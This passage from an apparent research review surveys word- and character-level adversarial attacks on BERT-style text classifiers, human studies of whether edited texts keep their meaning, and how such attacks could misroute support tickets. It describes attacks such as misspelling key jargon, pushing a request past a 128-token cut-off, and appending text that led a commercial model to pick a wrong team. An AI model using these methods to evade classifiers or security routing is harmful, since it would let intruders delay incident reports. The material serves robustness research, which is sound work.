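*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks a word and uses BERT to predict replacements from the context. In the paper's example, "The restaurant service was poor", an embedding may give "broke" as a replacement for "poor", while BERT can predict "terrible". BERT may also replace "good" with "bad" in "the food was good". To exclude such changes, BAE takes BERT's top 50 predictions and requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.8, although a sentence encoder may miss a single word that reverses the meaning. BAE can also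 insert a new word next to an existing one. The table shows BERT's accuracy on two tasks, one of which is sorting questions by type.

| Attack | Question types | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 85.3% |
| TextFooler | 42.8% | 30.7% |
| BAE, replacing words | 37.2% | 44.1% |
| BAE, inserting words | 32.2% | 32.1% |
| BAE, replacing or inserting at each word | 23.6% | 20.3% |
| BAE, replacing and inserting at each word | 20.2% | 19.2% |

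BAE with replacements alone did better than TextFooler on questions but worse on film reviews. Most of its advantage came from the inserted words. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BERT's proposals may be weak against a BERT classifier because the proposing model and the classifier started from the same network.

Insertions would also suit an attack on tickets, since every word the customer wrote stays in place. Questions with insertions had an average sentence similarity of 0.93 to the originals, compared with 0.87 for questions altered by TextFooler. But the classifiers were fairly robust when the attack could change up to 20% of a question's length, and the attack reached its full strength only at 40 to 50%, or about three or four words.

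### Changing a single word

In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) noticed that many successful attacks had changed only one word. They reran several attacks on BERT and added their own, SP-Attack, which changes at most one word. CLARE, another attack in the comparison, uses a language model to replace, insert or merge words.

| Attack | News: success | Of these, one word changed | Film reviews: success | Of these, one word changed |
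|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |
| SP-Attack | 82.7% | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |

Multiplying TextFooler's two news figures shows that it flipped about 11% of the news texts with a single near-synonym. For film reviews, the share is about 36%. SP-Attack's rates are much higher because it looks for words that flip many different texts, rather than for synonyms.

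Xu and colleagues define a word's flip capability as the share of correctly classified texts that change category when the word replaces some other word in them. Testing every word at every position in every text took 197 GPU hours for the news classifier. Their faster method requires full access. It hides one word of the text at a time and calculates the gradient at the gap, written g. For each word w in the vocabulary, it then estimates the log of the correct category's probability as

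log p(y | gap) + g · (e_w − e_gap),

where e_w and e_gap are the embeddings of the word and of the mask placeholder. One pass through the network gives estimates for all 30,000 words at that position. The method tries the most promising words on the classifier and stops after a long run of failures.

On news topics, 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each flip the classification of at least 6.5% of the texts, and the top 0.1%, about 30 words, could flip 38.7% or more. For example, Xu and colleagues repeatedly moved business stories to the technology category by inserting "online". These figures are calculated without regard to meaning, so they include replacements that destroy the sentence.

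SP-Attack takes the 50 words with the highest flip capability and tries them in different positions. A 15-word ticket allows 15 × 50 = 750 versions. Of the versions that change the category, it picks the one that best combines similarity to the original with fluency. An attacker needs full access to the classifier to find the 50 words, but not to use them. Xu and colleagues describe an insider who calculates the list and leaks it. Their proposed defence, SP-Defense, trains the classifier on single-word edits.

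*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) proves that some texts keep their category no matter which single word an attacker replaces or what the replacement is. In another text, changing "U.S." to "China" was enough to change the predicted category from technology to world news.

TextFooler's success rate of 65.2% on news is well below the 87% implied by the original results, mainly because Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the edited text had a sentence similarity above 0.8 to the unedited text. In the original experiment, similarity on news topics averaged 0.57. Garg and Ramakrishnan's figures for film-review sentences fit this explanation. In their test, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 30.7% at an average similarity of 0.90, compared with 11.5% at 0.65 in the original experiment.

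The stricter count is probably only part of the explanation, though. If similarities average 0.57 and none is negative, at most 0.57/0.8, or 71%, of the texts can exceed 0.8, which would limit the success rate to about 62%. So the rerun must have produced edits closer to the originals than the 2019 experiment did, perhaps because of differences in the code or in the copy of BERT.

### Newer encoders

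More recent encoders classify clean text better than BERT but are hardly more robust to TextFooler. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) ran TextAttack's version of TextFooler, with its default settings, against classifiers without defences on the complete test sets of two film-review collections.

| Encoder | Parameters | SST-2: before | After | MR: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
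| BERT | 109 million | 91.5% | 6.6% | 85.6% | 3.9% |
| RoBERTa | 124 million | 93.8% | 7.8% | 88.7% | 6.8% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 184 million | 95.2% | 8.6% | 90.7% | 9.9% |
| BGE-M3 | 567 million | 93.4% | 6.6% | 87.2% | 5.2% |

BGE-M3, a 2024 embedding model, has about five times as many parameters as BERT but did no better on SST-2 after the attack. The task mattered more than the encoder. When the four models judged whether one science sentence follows from another, between 43% and 47% of their answers survived TextFooler.

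*Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) reports attack success rates between 30% and 78% across widely used open-source classifiers. A company that downloads a popular classifier therefore can't assume that others have already made it robust.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) introduces GAversary, the newest attack of this type, which returns to genetic search. Like the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, it chooses the words to replace at random. To find replacements, it hides the word, estimates an embedding for the gap from up to four words on either side, and looks for the nearest words in a counter-fitted embedding. It has no filter for part of speech or sentence similarity. Singh and colleagues compared it with BAE and with A2T, a fast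 attack that ranks words by gradient and replaces them with counter-fitted neighbours. The figures below are for BERT.

| Attack | Film reviews: accuracy after | Words changed | Queries | News: accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | | | 95.1% | | |
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 | 82.9% | 7.7% | 27 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 | 81.6% | 7.3% | 123 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 | 73.2% | 12.3% | 218 |

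GAversary flipped 77% of the correctly classified film reviews but only 23% of the news texts. It was the most damaging of the three attacks on both tasks, but it also changed the most words, so its search may be no better than BAE's at a given number of edits. TextFooler reached 87% on news but changed nearly twice as many words, so the 2026 result is weak evidence that news classifiers have become harder to attack, particularly since BERT is the newest model in the experiment.

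GAversary made some poor replacements, such as "the" with "per", and "figures" with "numerals" in "figures from the real-life story", which again used the wrong sense of the word. All three attacks replaced names with other names, such as Melbourne with other Australian cities, and A2T changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday". City names appear in similar contexts to one another, as do weekdays, so their embeddings are close. Changing Melbourne to Sydney in a ticket about a broken printer changes the request, so a classifier that then sends the ticket to the Sydney team is correct.

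### From two categories to dozens

Most of these experiments test sentiment classifiers, which choose between two opposite labels, and a few words may decide which. A text often contains more words that indicate its topic. In the invoice ticket, "invoice", "charge" and "refund" all point to Billing, and an attacker may have to replace several of them. The results for news topics are consistent with this. TextFooler changed a larger share of the words in news texts than in any set of reviews, and its single-word edits worked about a third as often on news as on film reviews. But the news texts were also longer than the film-review sentences, and length could explain some of the difference.

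Finer categories give an untargeted attack more ways to succeed, especially where neighbouring categories share most of their vocabulary. Suppose a service splits Billing into Invoices, Payments and Refunds. An edit that moves a ticket from Invoices to Payments now sends it to the wrong team, whereas before the split the ticket would have stayed in Billing.

Targeted attacks become harder as the number of categories grows. Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, attacked an LSTM trained on posts from 20 online discussion groups, which they also merged into six broad subjects. They tried to make the model assign political posts to each of the other categories and report average success rates of 75% with six categories and 41% with 20. Part of this gap arises because the attack could choose from 300 neighbours per word in the six-category test and 200 in the other. With 200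 neighbours in both, the averages are 68% and 41%.

The target category mattered even more. With six categories and 200 neighbours, the attack moved all 100 test posts from politics to recreation, but only one to computing. Political words have few neighbours that suggest computing. For the same reason, an attacker could probably move a ticket from Billing to Refunds more easily than to Hardware.

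These figures are a rough guide at best. The 20-category model classified only 67.3% of unedited posts correctly, and lists of 200 or 300 neighbours from an ordinary embedding contain many words that aren't synonyms. Pal and Tople also started from only one subject, so another subject might have given different averages.

The number of categories also affects how high a wrong category must score to win. With two categories, the winner always scores more than 0.50, but with 78, a wrong category can win with a much lower score, often too low for automatic routing. Even with two categories, an attack that stops as soon as the predicted category changes may leave a low score. In one of Alzantot and colleagues' examples, the model classified the original review as negative with a score of 0.78 and the altered review as positive with a score of 0.598, just below the lower of Gupta's two thresholds.

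## Studies of human readers

The success rates given so far count edits that change a model's answer, but only human readers can establish whether the original category still applies. Several research groups have shown edited texts to readers, but asked them different questions and got very different answers. The texts were film and business reviews, news, tweets, factual claims and pairs of sentences, and none were support tickets.

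### Four questions about an edited ticket

A tester can ask readers whether they understand an edited ticket, how they would categorize it, whether it means the same as the original, and whether it looks altered by a program. An edit can do well on one question and badly on another, as these invented examples show.

| Original | Edited | Readable? | Same category? | Same meaning? | Looks altered? |
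|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "my invoice shows a duplicate charge" | "my invioce shows a duplicate chrge" | yes | yes | yes | no, just hurried |
| "my invoice shows a duplicate charge" | "my receipt shows a duplicate load" | partly | probably | no | yes |
| "refund my March invoice" | "refund my May invoice" | yes | yes | no | no |
| "please enable my account" | "please disable my account" | yes | perhaps not | no | no |

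The definition of an adversarial example requires only that the altered ticket still belong in the same category. A customer who wants help also needs staff to understand the request, so the dates, names and amounts must stay the same. If March became May, the ticket would still belong in Billing, but staff would refund the wrong invoice. Whether a message looks suspicious matters mainly to an intruder who rewrites a colleague's report of a break-in, because an odd-looking message might prompt someone to phone the colleague.

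### Would people choose the same category?

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler's edits on 100 film-review sentences and 100 sentence pairs. For each task, two native English speakers labelled a shuffled mix of original and edited texts. Their labels for the original and edited versions agreed for 92% of the film-review sentences and 85% of the sentence pairs. Because the sample had only 100 film-review sentences, the true figure for film reviews could be from about 85% to 96%.

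*AdvExpander* (2020) reported a less favourable result. Three crowd workers labelled each text, and the majority label was right for only 71.5% of the question pairs that TextFooler had edited. In one pair, TextFooler had changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer". The researchers were promoting a rival attack. The same edits would probably change fewer topic labels, because a single word can decide whether two questions are duplicates.

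In the largest study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) recruited 378 adults, 200 of them through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. They used TextAttack to run nine word-substitution attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews. Each participant first labelled five edited and five unedited texts of at most 50 words as positive or negative, without seeing two versions of the same text. Participants also judged whether each text was human-written or computer-altered. Later, they compared four more edited texts with the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the edits preserved the meaning.

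| Attack | Source of new words | Correct label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.8% | 21.4% | |
| IGA | word embedding | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | word embedding | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | word embedding | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | word embedding | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-ATTACK | language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
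| PSO | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

Over all nine attacks, participants chose the correct label for 71.9% of the edited texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put the other 28.1% in a different class. This overstates the effect of the edits, because participants also mislabelled 11.2% of the unedited texts. Suppose readers misjudge 11.2% of all texts, and the attacks really reverse the sentiment of a share s. Then

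0.719 = 0.888 × (1 − s) + 0.112 × s,

which gives s ≈ 0.22. The same calculation gives about 43% for BAE and CLARE but only 4% for TextFooler. With roughly 200 labels per attack, the study can't distinguish TextFooler's 4% from zero.

The four attacks that did best on this measure take their replacements from word embeddings. Language models often propose opposites, which do the most harm to sentiment labels, so the attacks that use language models might do better on topic labels.

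*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) helps explain how TextFooler can fool a model without changing a reader's label. On news texts, the median word that TextFooler removed had occurred 736 times in the classifier's training texts, while the median replacement had occurred 18 times. About 67% of the removed words had their highest relative frequency in the correct category, compared with 25% of the replacements, which is what chance would give with four categories. TextFooler therefore seems to replace familiar evidence with words that give the model almost no information, although a person may know them well. By contrast, only 9% of BAE's replacements were most common in the correct category, so most of them pointed to another topic.

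### Does the edited text mean the same?

Jin and colleagues also asked their judges whether each edited sentence was similar to the original (counted as 1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The averages were 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for sentence pairs, which suggests that TextFooler hardly changes the meaning.

TextAttack's developers disputed this. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. They showed crowd workers both versions of each text with the differences highlighted, and asked whether they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. Ten workers rated each text from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 100 texts for each combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler's edits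 averaged 3.28 and those of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had set. In one film review, TextFooler had changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "ride" to "motorbike".

Hauser and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge one substitution at a time. For each of four attacks on BERT, they collected 100 substitutions from news texts and business reviews and showed each one in an 11-word stretch of the text. Workers rated how much they agreed that the meaning was the same on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

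| Attack | Average rating | Rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many complete attacks preserve the meaning. They assumed that if a share q of single replacements is acceptable, the chance that all the replacements in an attack on i words are acceptable is q^i. For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so the chance is 24% with one changed word, 6% with two and 1.4% with three. Averaging over the number of words each attack had changed, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve the meaning, and about 1% of BAE's. Their widely quoted figure that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning comes from these estimates.

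That figure is an estimate, because no one rated the complete texts. It assumes good replacements are scattered at random over the texts. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, partly because readers are harder to satisfy when several words have changed. It could also be too low. In the extreme case where some texts receive only good replacements and the rest only bad ones, and all texts have the same number of changes, still only 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid.

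In the first trial of Hauser and colleagues' survey, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, so the researchers had to add a note explaining that fitting the same context wasn't enough. For *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov had five people rate each pair of texts, including offensive tweets and reviews. They found that up to 70% of the adversarial examples should be discarded because the meaning had changed, and they recommend reporting a "real" success rate that counts only attacks readers judge to preserve the meaning.

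### Word changes and character changes in one competition

Results from the 2024 CheckThat! competition can be used to compare word edits with character edits. Six teams attacked classifiers that detect misinformation. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) report both automatic and manual scores in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*. For the manual scores, they drew 100 successful examples per team from a fact-checking task. A participant and an organiser judged each example, and a third person settled disagreements. The last column below is the share of texts that fooled the classifier multiplied by the share of successful examples that kept their meaning.

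| Team | Main edits | Fooled the classifier | Automatic meaning score | Meaning kept, according to people | Fooled it and kept the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | look-alike characters | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |
| MMU_NLP | characters and words | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | look-alike characters, split words | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | words | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
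| OpenFact | words | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | words | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |

TextTrojaners had the best overall automatic score on this task and the worst manual one. Its texts scored 0.84 out of 1 on the automatic measure of meaning, but people judged that only 7% of them had kept their meaning. When human judgements are included, the three teams that edited characters score far higher than the others.

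Fact-checking is an unusually strict test, because changing 1990 to 1991 changes a claim's meaning. The same edit to a support ticket might not change its category but might still mislead whoever handles it. A service can also convert many look-alike characters back to ordinary letters before classification, a weakness of these attacks that the manual scores don't reflect.

### Success rates when the meaning has to survive

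Morris and colleagues used their workers' ratings to set stricter thresholds for TextFooler. On average, people agreed that a replacement preserved the meaning only when the two words had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, compared with TextFooler's original threshold of 0.5. For whole passages, the threshold was 0.98, measured with a BERT sentence encoder. The resulting version, TFAdjusted, also rejects any edit that introduces an error according to the grammar checker LanguageTool.

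| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (film-review sentences) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The success rate against BERT fell by between 71 and 88 percentage points. The grammar rule caused almost none of this drop. Without it, the success rate on film-review sentences rose from 10.6% to only 11.6%. Dropping the passage threshold raised it to 28.7%, and dropping the word threshold raised it to 52.9%. An attacker therefore gains much more from accepting looser synonyms than from ignoring grammar. A better search method, a genetic algorithm, succeeded on only 12.0% of the sentences under the same strict rules and needed about 160 times as many queries.

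These thresholds come from average ratings, so they will let through some edits that change the meaning and reject some that don't. Hauser and colleagues criticise them for rejecting acceptable edits, because workers in their study accepted a number of replacements with lower similarity. The true success rate of meaning-preserving synonym attacks may therefore be somewhat higher than 5% to 14%.

Hauser and colleagues also made TextFooler's sentence filter compare each new version with the original instead of the previous one. With the thresholds unchanged, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news and from 90.5% to 49.2% on business reviews. With minimum similarities of 0.8 for words and 0.90 for passages, the rates fell further to 7.5% and 11.1%.

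### Bad grammar and suspicion

Judges in Jin and colleagues' test rated the grammar of film reviews at 4.22 out of 5 before TextFooler's edits and 4.01 afterwards. Morris and colleagues ran the texts through LanguageTool and report that 38% of the edits introduced grammatical errors. This matches TextFooler's average across five datasets, where the results ranged from 20% to 61%. People seldom make some of these errors. Across 3,115 edited texts, LanguageTool found "a" or "an" before a plural 294 times, compared with 20 times in the originals.

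People also introduce errors when they write attacks. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), the same kind of checker found more errors after the edit than before in 34.7% of the texts that people had altered by hand and 56.5% of those altered by TextFooler.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants judged 44.6% of the edited texts with grammar errors to be computer-altered, and 73.0% of those without. One would expect bad grammar to make readers more suspicious, and the researchers may have reversed the answers by mistake. Their questionnaire asked whether the text "respects grammar rules", so "yes" meant that it had no errors. A reversal would also explain why participants appeared to report fewer errors in texts with more changed words, while LanguageTool found more errors in them.

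How often readers suspect an edited text depends heavily on how the researchers ask. Morris et al. and Dyrmishi et al. gave readers two possible answers, human or computer-altered. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) gave them five in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, from "very confident" that a human wrote the text to "very confident" that a computer altered it. They collected ratings for about 3,000 original and edited film-review sentences. The table counts their two most suspicious answers.

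| Study | Originals judged altered | TextFooler's texts judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 19% | 57% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 21% | 62% |
| Tonni and colleagues | 17% | 21% |

When given five answers to choose from, readers hardly distinguished TextFooler's texts from the originals. When three people rated the same sentence, all three gave the same answer for only 43 of 315 sentences. A claim that people notice 60% of adversarial texts therefore applies only to the questionnaire used.

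Tonni and colleagues also tested misspellings, using the attack by Pruthi and colleagues to change up to half the words in a text. Readers judged 30% of these texts to be altered, more than for TextFooler. But the instructions warned them that a computer had changed characters or words in some of the texts. Support staff get no such warning and often see typos, so they would probably suspect far fewer.

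An attacker can also try to make edits less conspicuous. Tonni and colleagues trained a model to predict suspicion scores and made TextFooler avoid edits with high predicted scores. They tested this on 23 sentences where TextFooler's first attempt had looked especially bad, and most judges preferred the new version of 18.

### How well people read misspelled words

Tests of adversarial typos have mostly not examined how people read misspelled text, but psychologists have studied this in detail. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tracked the eye movements of 30 students as they read 80 sentences. The researchers swapped letters in every content word with more than four letters, which was about 40% of the words. The last column converts the students' reading speeds into the time needed to read a 15-word ticket.

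| Letters swapped | Example | Words per minute | Slowdown | 15-word ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | | 3.5 seconds |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% | 4.0 seconds |
| At the end | problme | 189 | 26% | 4.8 seconds |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% | 5.5 seconds |

The students answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, although half of them said they hadn't understood a few words. A two-second delay is trivial for a help desk. An attack found by search may also change only one or two words in 15, far fewer than in this experiment. But it changes the words that matter most to the category, such as "invoice", and failing to recognise one of those loses more of the meaning than stumbling over a word like "shows".

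Age seems to make little difference to how well people read words with swapped letters. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* (Warrington, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) compared 20 young adults with 20 people aged 65 or over. Both groups understood the sentences normally, and swaps at the edges of words slowed both groups more than swaps inside words.

Replacing letters hurts reading much more than swapping them. Rayner and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which readers took three times as long when the inner letters were replaced by dissimilar ones, as in "prkylem", and four times as long when the first letters were, as in "fyoblem". Comprehension suffered too. Attackers therefore face a trade-off, because swaps are easier to read but did the least damage to BERT in the experiments by Pruthi and colleagues. The rule in those experiments against changing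 first and last letters fits the reading research well. Charmer's default settings have no such rule, so some of its edits will be harder to read.

The reading experiments used swaps and replacements, not deletions or insertions, and no participant had to categorise a text. The results make it very likely that staff could still sort a ticket with one or two inner-letter typos, but we can't derive a percentage from them.

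There is less research on swapped words. Mirault, Vandendaele and colleagues (2022), in *Transposed-word effects when reading serially*, describe an effect in which readers are slower and less accurate at rejecting "the white was cat big" as ungrammatical than "the white was cat slowly". Swapping two words makes only the first a correct sentence, so readers seem to repair some swaps without trying to. However, judging grammar is a different task from sorting requests.

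### How much a ticket attack needs

Some researchers think that these human tests are too strict. Chen and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Tonni and colleagues, argue that an adversarial text doesn't have to escape notice. Someone who wants to get an insult past a filter needs the target to understand it, but the spelling can look strange. Morris and colleagues also accept that some attacks need fewer or looser constraints. Their example is a person who uploads a pirated document with small alterations. The readers know about the changes and don't mind them, as long as they can follow the document.

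This argument is convincing for support tickets, since staff can't ignore a request just because it is badly written. A customer's attack succeeds if the classifier assigns the wrong category and staff can still work out what the customer wants.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on what the altered text is required to preserve. TextFooler succeeded on 86.6% of film-review sentences in Morris and colleagues' test. Requiring only that readers choose the same label would remove about 4% of these successes, judging by Dyrmishi and colleagues' figures, and leave a rate of about 83%. Requiring that the meaning survive by Morris and colleagues' standard lowers the rate to 10.6%. The 83% figure is rough because the two studies used different classifiers and partly different reviews, but the gap between the two rates is far too large to be due to that.

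For tickets, the right figure probably lies between these two. A reader can tell from its general tone that a review is negative, even if several words are wrong. Sorting a ticket into one of 78 categories can depend on a single product name, and "duplicate load" might lead a reader to choose the wrong team as well. An intruder who only wants to delay a report has the easiest task, because an unintelligible report also causes a delay, even though it isn't an adversarial example.

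A service can find its own figure by having the people who normally sort its tickets categorise a shuffled mix of edited and unedited ones, without seeing two versions of the same ticket. The unedited tickets provide a baseline, because experienced staff also disagree about ordinary requests. If staff choose the recorded category for 90% of the unedited tickets and 85% of the edited ones, the edits account for only about five of the 15 points of disagreement on the edited tickets. Staff should also write down what they would do next for each ticket, because a category label wouldn't show that an edit had changed March to May.

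## Evidence from ticket data and deployed services

No one appears to have published an attack on a working ticket system using typos, synonyms or reorderings. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on invented tickets, voice assistant requests and commercial services that classify reviews. Other researchers have built classifiers for real tickets but did not attack those classifiers.

### Attacks on tickets and customer requests

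The closest test, in Bodner's *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), used 300 support tickets that Bodner had made up. Bodner appended text to each ticket claiming that a particular wrong team was the right one, and counted a success only if the model chose that team. For 40 tickets, a program searched for the most effective claim, using up to 100 queries per ticket. Against a word-count classifier trained on 2,000 synthetic tickets, the search succeeded on 13 tickets (32.5%) with access to the classifier's scores and on 7 (17.5%) with access only to its labels. A commercial model that receives the list of teams with every request chose the wrong team named in the added text in almost every attack.

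A word-count classifier doesn't interpret claims about which team is right, so these attacks probably succeeded because the added text contained words associated with the wrong team. The added text also made some tickets hard for people to sort. In a blind audit of 124 successful attacks, 56 tickets clearly kept their correct team, 55 were ambiguous and 13 now belonged with a different team.

Appending a false claim is a much larger change than a typo. Other attacks on commercial models of this type, such as *JevBreak* (2026) and *FlipJev* (2026), also add text instead of altering the sender's words.

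Two public collections of short customer requests resemble ticket data. Banking77 has 77 categories of questions to a bank, and CLINC150 has 150 categories of requests to an assistant. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes adversarial test sets for both. GPT-4o created them by either adding keywords from a wrong category to a request or replacing the original category's keywords with them. The second method can easily change the correct category, for example by turning a question about a lost card into one about a declined card.

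*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) applies typos, WordNet synonyms and local word shuffles to 5%, 10% or 20% of positions, to imitate the noise in company texts such as tickets. But the edits are random, and the experiment measures whether the explanation of a prediction stays the same. The malicious bug reports in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) are designed to make automatic repair programs write harmful code, not to change a report's category.

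### Two classifiers trained on real tickets

Tuggener and colleagues trained their banking router on about 12,000 tickets in 78 categories. The largest category had more than 1,400 tickets, and about half the categories had fewer than 100. Simple models matched or outperformed fine-tuned encoders and took far less time to train.

| Model | Input | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
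| Support vector machine | character runs | 78.1% | 17 seconds |
| Naive Bayes | character runs | 76.2% | 5 seconds |
| Multilingual E5 (encoder) | subword tokens | 75.9% | about 12 hours |
| Logistic regression | character runs | 75.7% | 70 seconds |
| Multilingual DeBERTa (encoder) | subword tokens | 71.6% | about 12 hours |

The support vector machine, a linear classifier, ranked the correct category among its top three for 89.8% of tickets. In more than half of its mistakes, the correct category was its second or third choice. Its confidence scores differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points. Combining it with two other simple models reduced this gap to 3.6 points and raised accuracy to 79.6%. The combined model still correctly classified 78.0% of about 2,000 tickets from a later six-month period.

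*AI-Based Classification of IT Support Requests in Enterprise Service Management Systems* (2026), a study from Klaipeda University in Lithuania, used a larger collection, more than 87,000 tickets from a company whose staff write mainly in Lithuanian and sometimes in English. Logistic regression handled common, well-defined categories reliably, while multilingual encoders were better at rare and complex ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the banking results, because the Lithuanian word-count model used only the 10,000 most frequent words, while the banking models used runs of characters, which can capture parts of rare words.

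### What these systems imply for an attacker

Neither study tested an attack, so the points below are inferences from how the systems work.

It should be easier to move a ticket out of a rare category than into one. A model that accounts for category frequencies starts with odds of at least 14 to 1 for the largest banking category over a category with fewer than 100 tickets. The ticket's words have to outweigh those odds to place it in the rare category, so damaging one or two of them may be enough to send it to a more common one. This would help an intruder who wants to keep a report away from a small security team, but hinder a customer who wants to get into a small priority queue.

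Classifiers that rely on character runs are vulnerable to typos in short jargon words. Tuggener and colleagues' example is "pain", the name of a family of payment messages in the ISO 20022 banking standard. A simple search for this word identifies payment tickets almost perfectly. Counting the space at either end, "pain" contains nine runs of three to five characters, and none of them remains if the sender types "pian". The longer word "backhand" kept five of its eight three-character runs after losing a letter. The banking encoder classified only 88% of the "pain" tickets correctly, no better than payment tickets in general. This suggests that it hardly used the word, in which case misspelling "pain" would do it less harm.

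Synonym attacks should handle jargon worse. If an English ticket used "pain" as a banking term, TextFooler's word embedding would probably link it to suffering and produce replacements such as "ache", which would confuse the bank's staff.

The Lithuanian system limits the damage in two ways. Help-desk agents set each ticket's priority by hand, so fooling the classifier can't make a request urgent. An analyst also reviews the proposed category and team, so an edit that fools the model produces only a wrong suggestion. The protection from this review depends on how carefully analysts check suggestions that are usually right.

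Another weakness of the system's BERT model is that it cuts off every ticket after 128 tokens. A sender could push the actual request past this point by opening with a long account of the background, which requires no search and no misspellings.

### Voice-assistant requests at Amazon

In *Semi-supervised Adversarial Text Generation based on Seq2Seq models*, Le, Le and colleagues (2022) attacked intent classifiers, which sort requests by what the user wants. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, fine-tuned BERT on real German and French requests from a commercial voice assistant. They attacked copies trained for the experiment, not the live system.

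Researchers ran four TextAttack recipes and then checked each successful edit with a separate paraphrase detector, trained to accept two requests as paraphrases only if they had the same intent and mentioned the same names and other details.

| Attack | German: success | After paraphrase check | French: success | After paraphrase check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 92.4% | 27.6% | 94.2% | 30.5% |
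| BAE | 66.9% | 14.6% | 78.4% | 28.2% |
| TextBugger | 64.1% | 27.3% | 38.5% | 21.6% |
| TextFooler | 43.4% | 9.9% | 70.5% | 25.2% |
| Le and colleagues' own attack | 61.9% | 46.7% | 86.4% | 45.1% |

The check removed more than two-thirds of DeepWordBug's successes, but this figure may not hold for typed tickets. A speech recogniser had produced the requests, so they contained few if any spelling mistakes, and the detector may have rejected typos that a person would read easily. DeepWordBug's 92.4% also hardly matters to a voice assistant, because a speaker cannot introduce misspellings such as "invioce".

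The detector's strictness also varied between datasets. On MASSIVE, a public set of voice-assistant requests, it lowered DeepWordBug's success rate by less than one percentage point. No human reviewers judged the edits, so it is unclear which result is more accurate.

Le and colleagues designed their own attack to find rewordings that real users might produce. It has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on a large number of unlabelled user requests.
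2. Find pairs of requests with similar embeddings but different predicted intents.
3. Keep the pairs that the paraphrase detector accepts.
4. Train T5, a model that turns one text into another, to rewrite requests in the same way.

In one example, the attack changed "add this song to blues roots" to "add this tune to my blues playlist", and the classifier chose the intent for playing music. The comparison favours this attack, because it uses the same paraphrase detector to select its edits. Even so, the check reduced its success rate on SNIPS from 90.4% to 12%, compared with 65.7% for TextFooler. Some of its rewordings also change the request. It turned "rate this textbook a zero" into "give this textbook a three", which keeps the intent but would record the wrong rating.

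### TextBugger and commercial services in 2018

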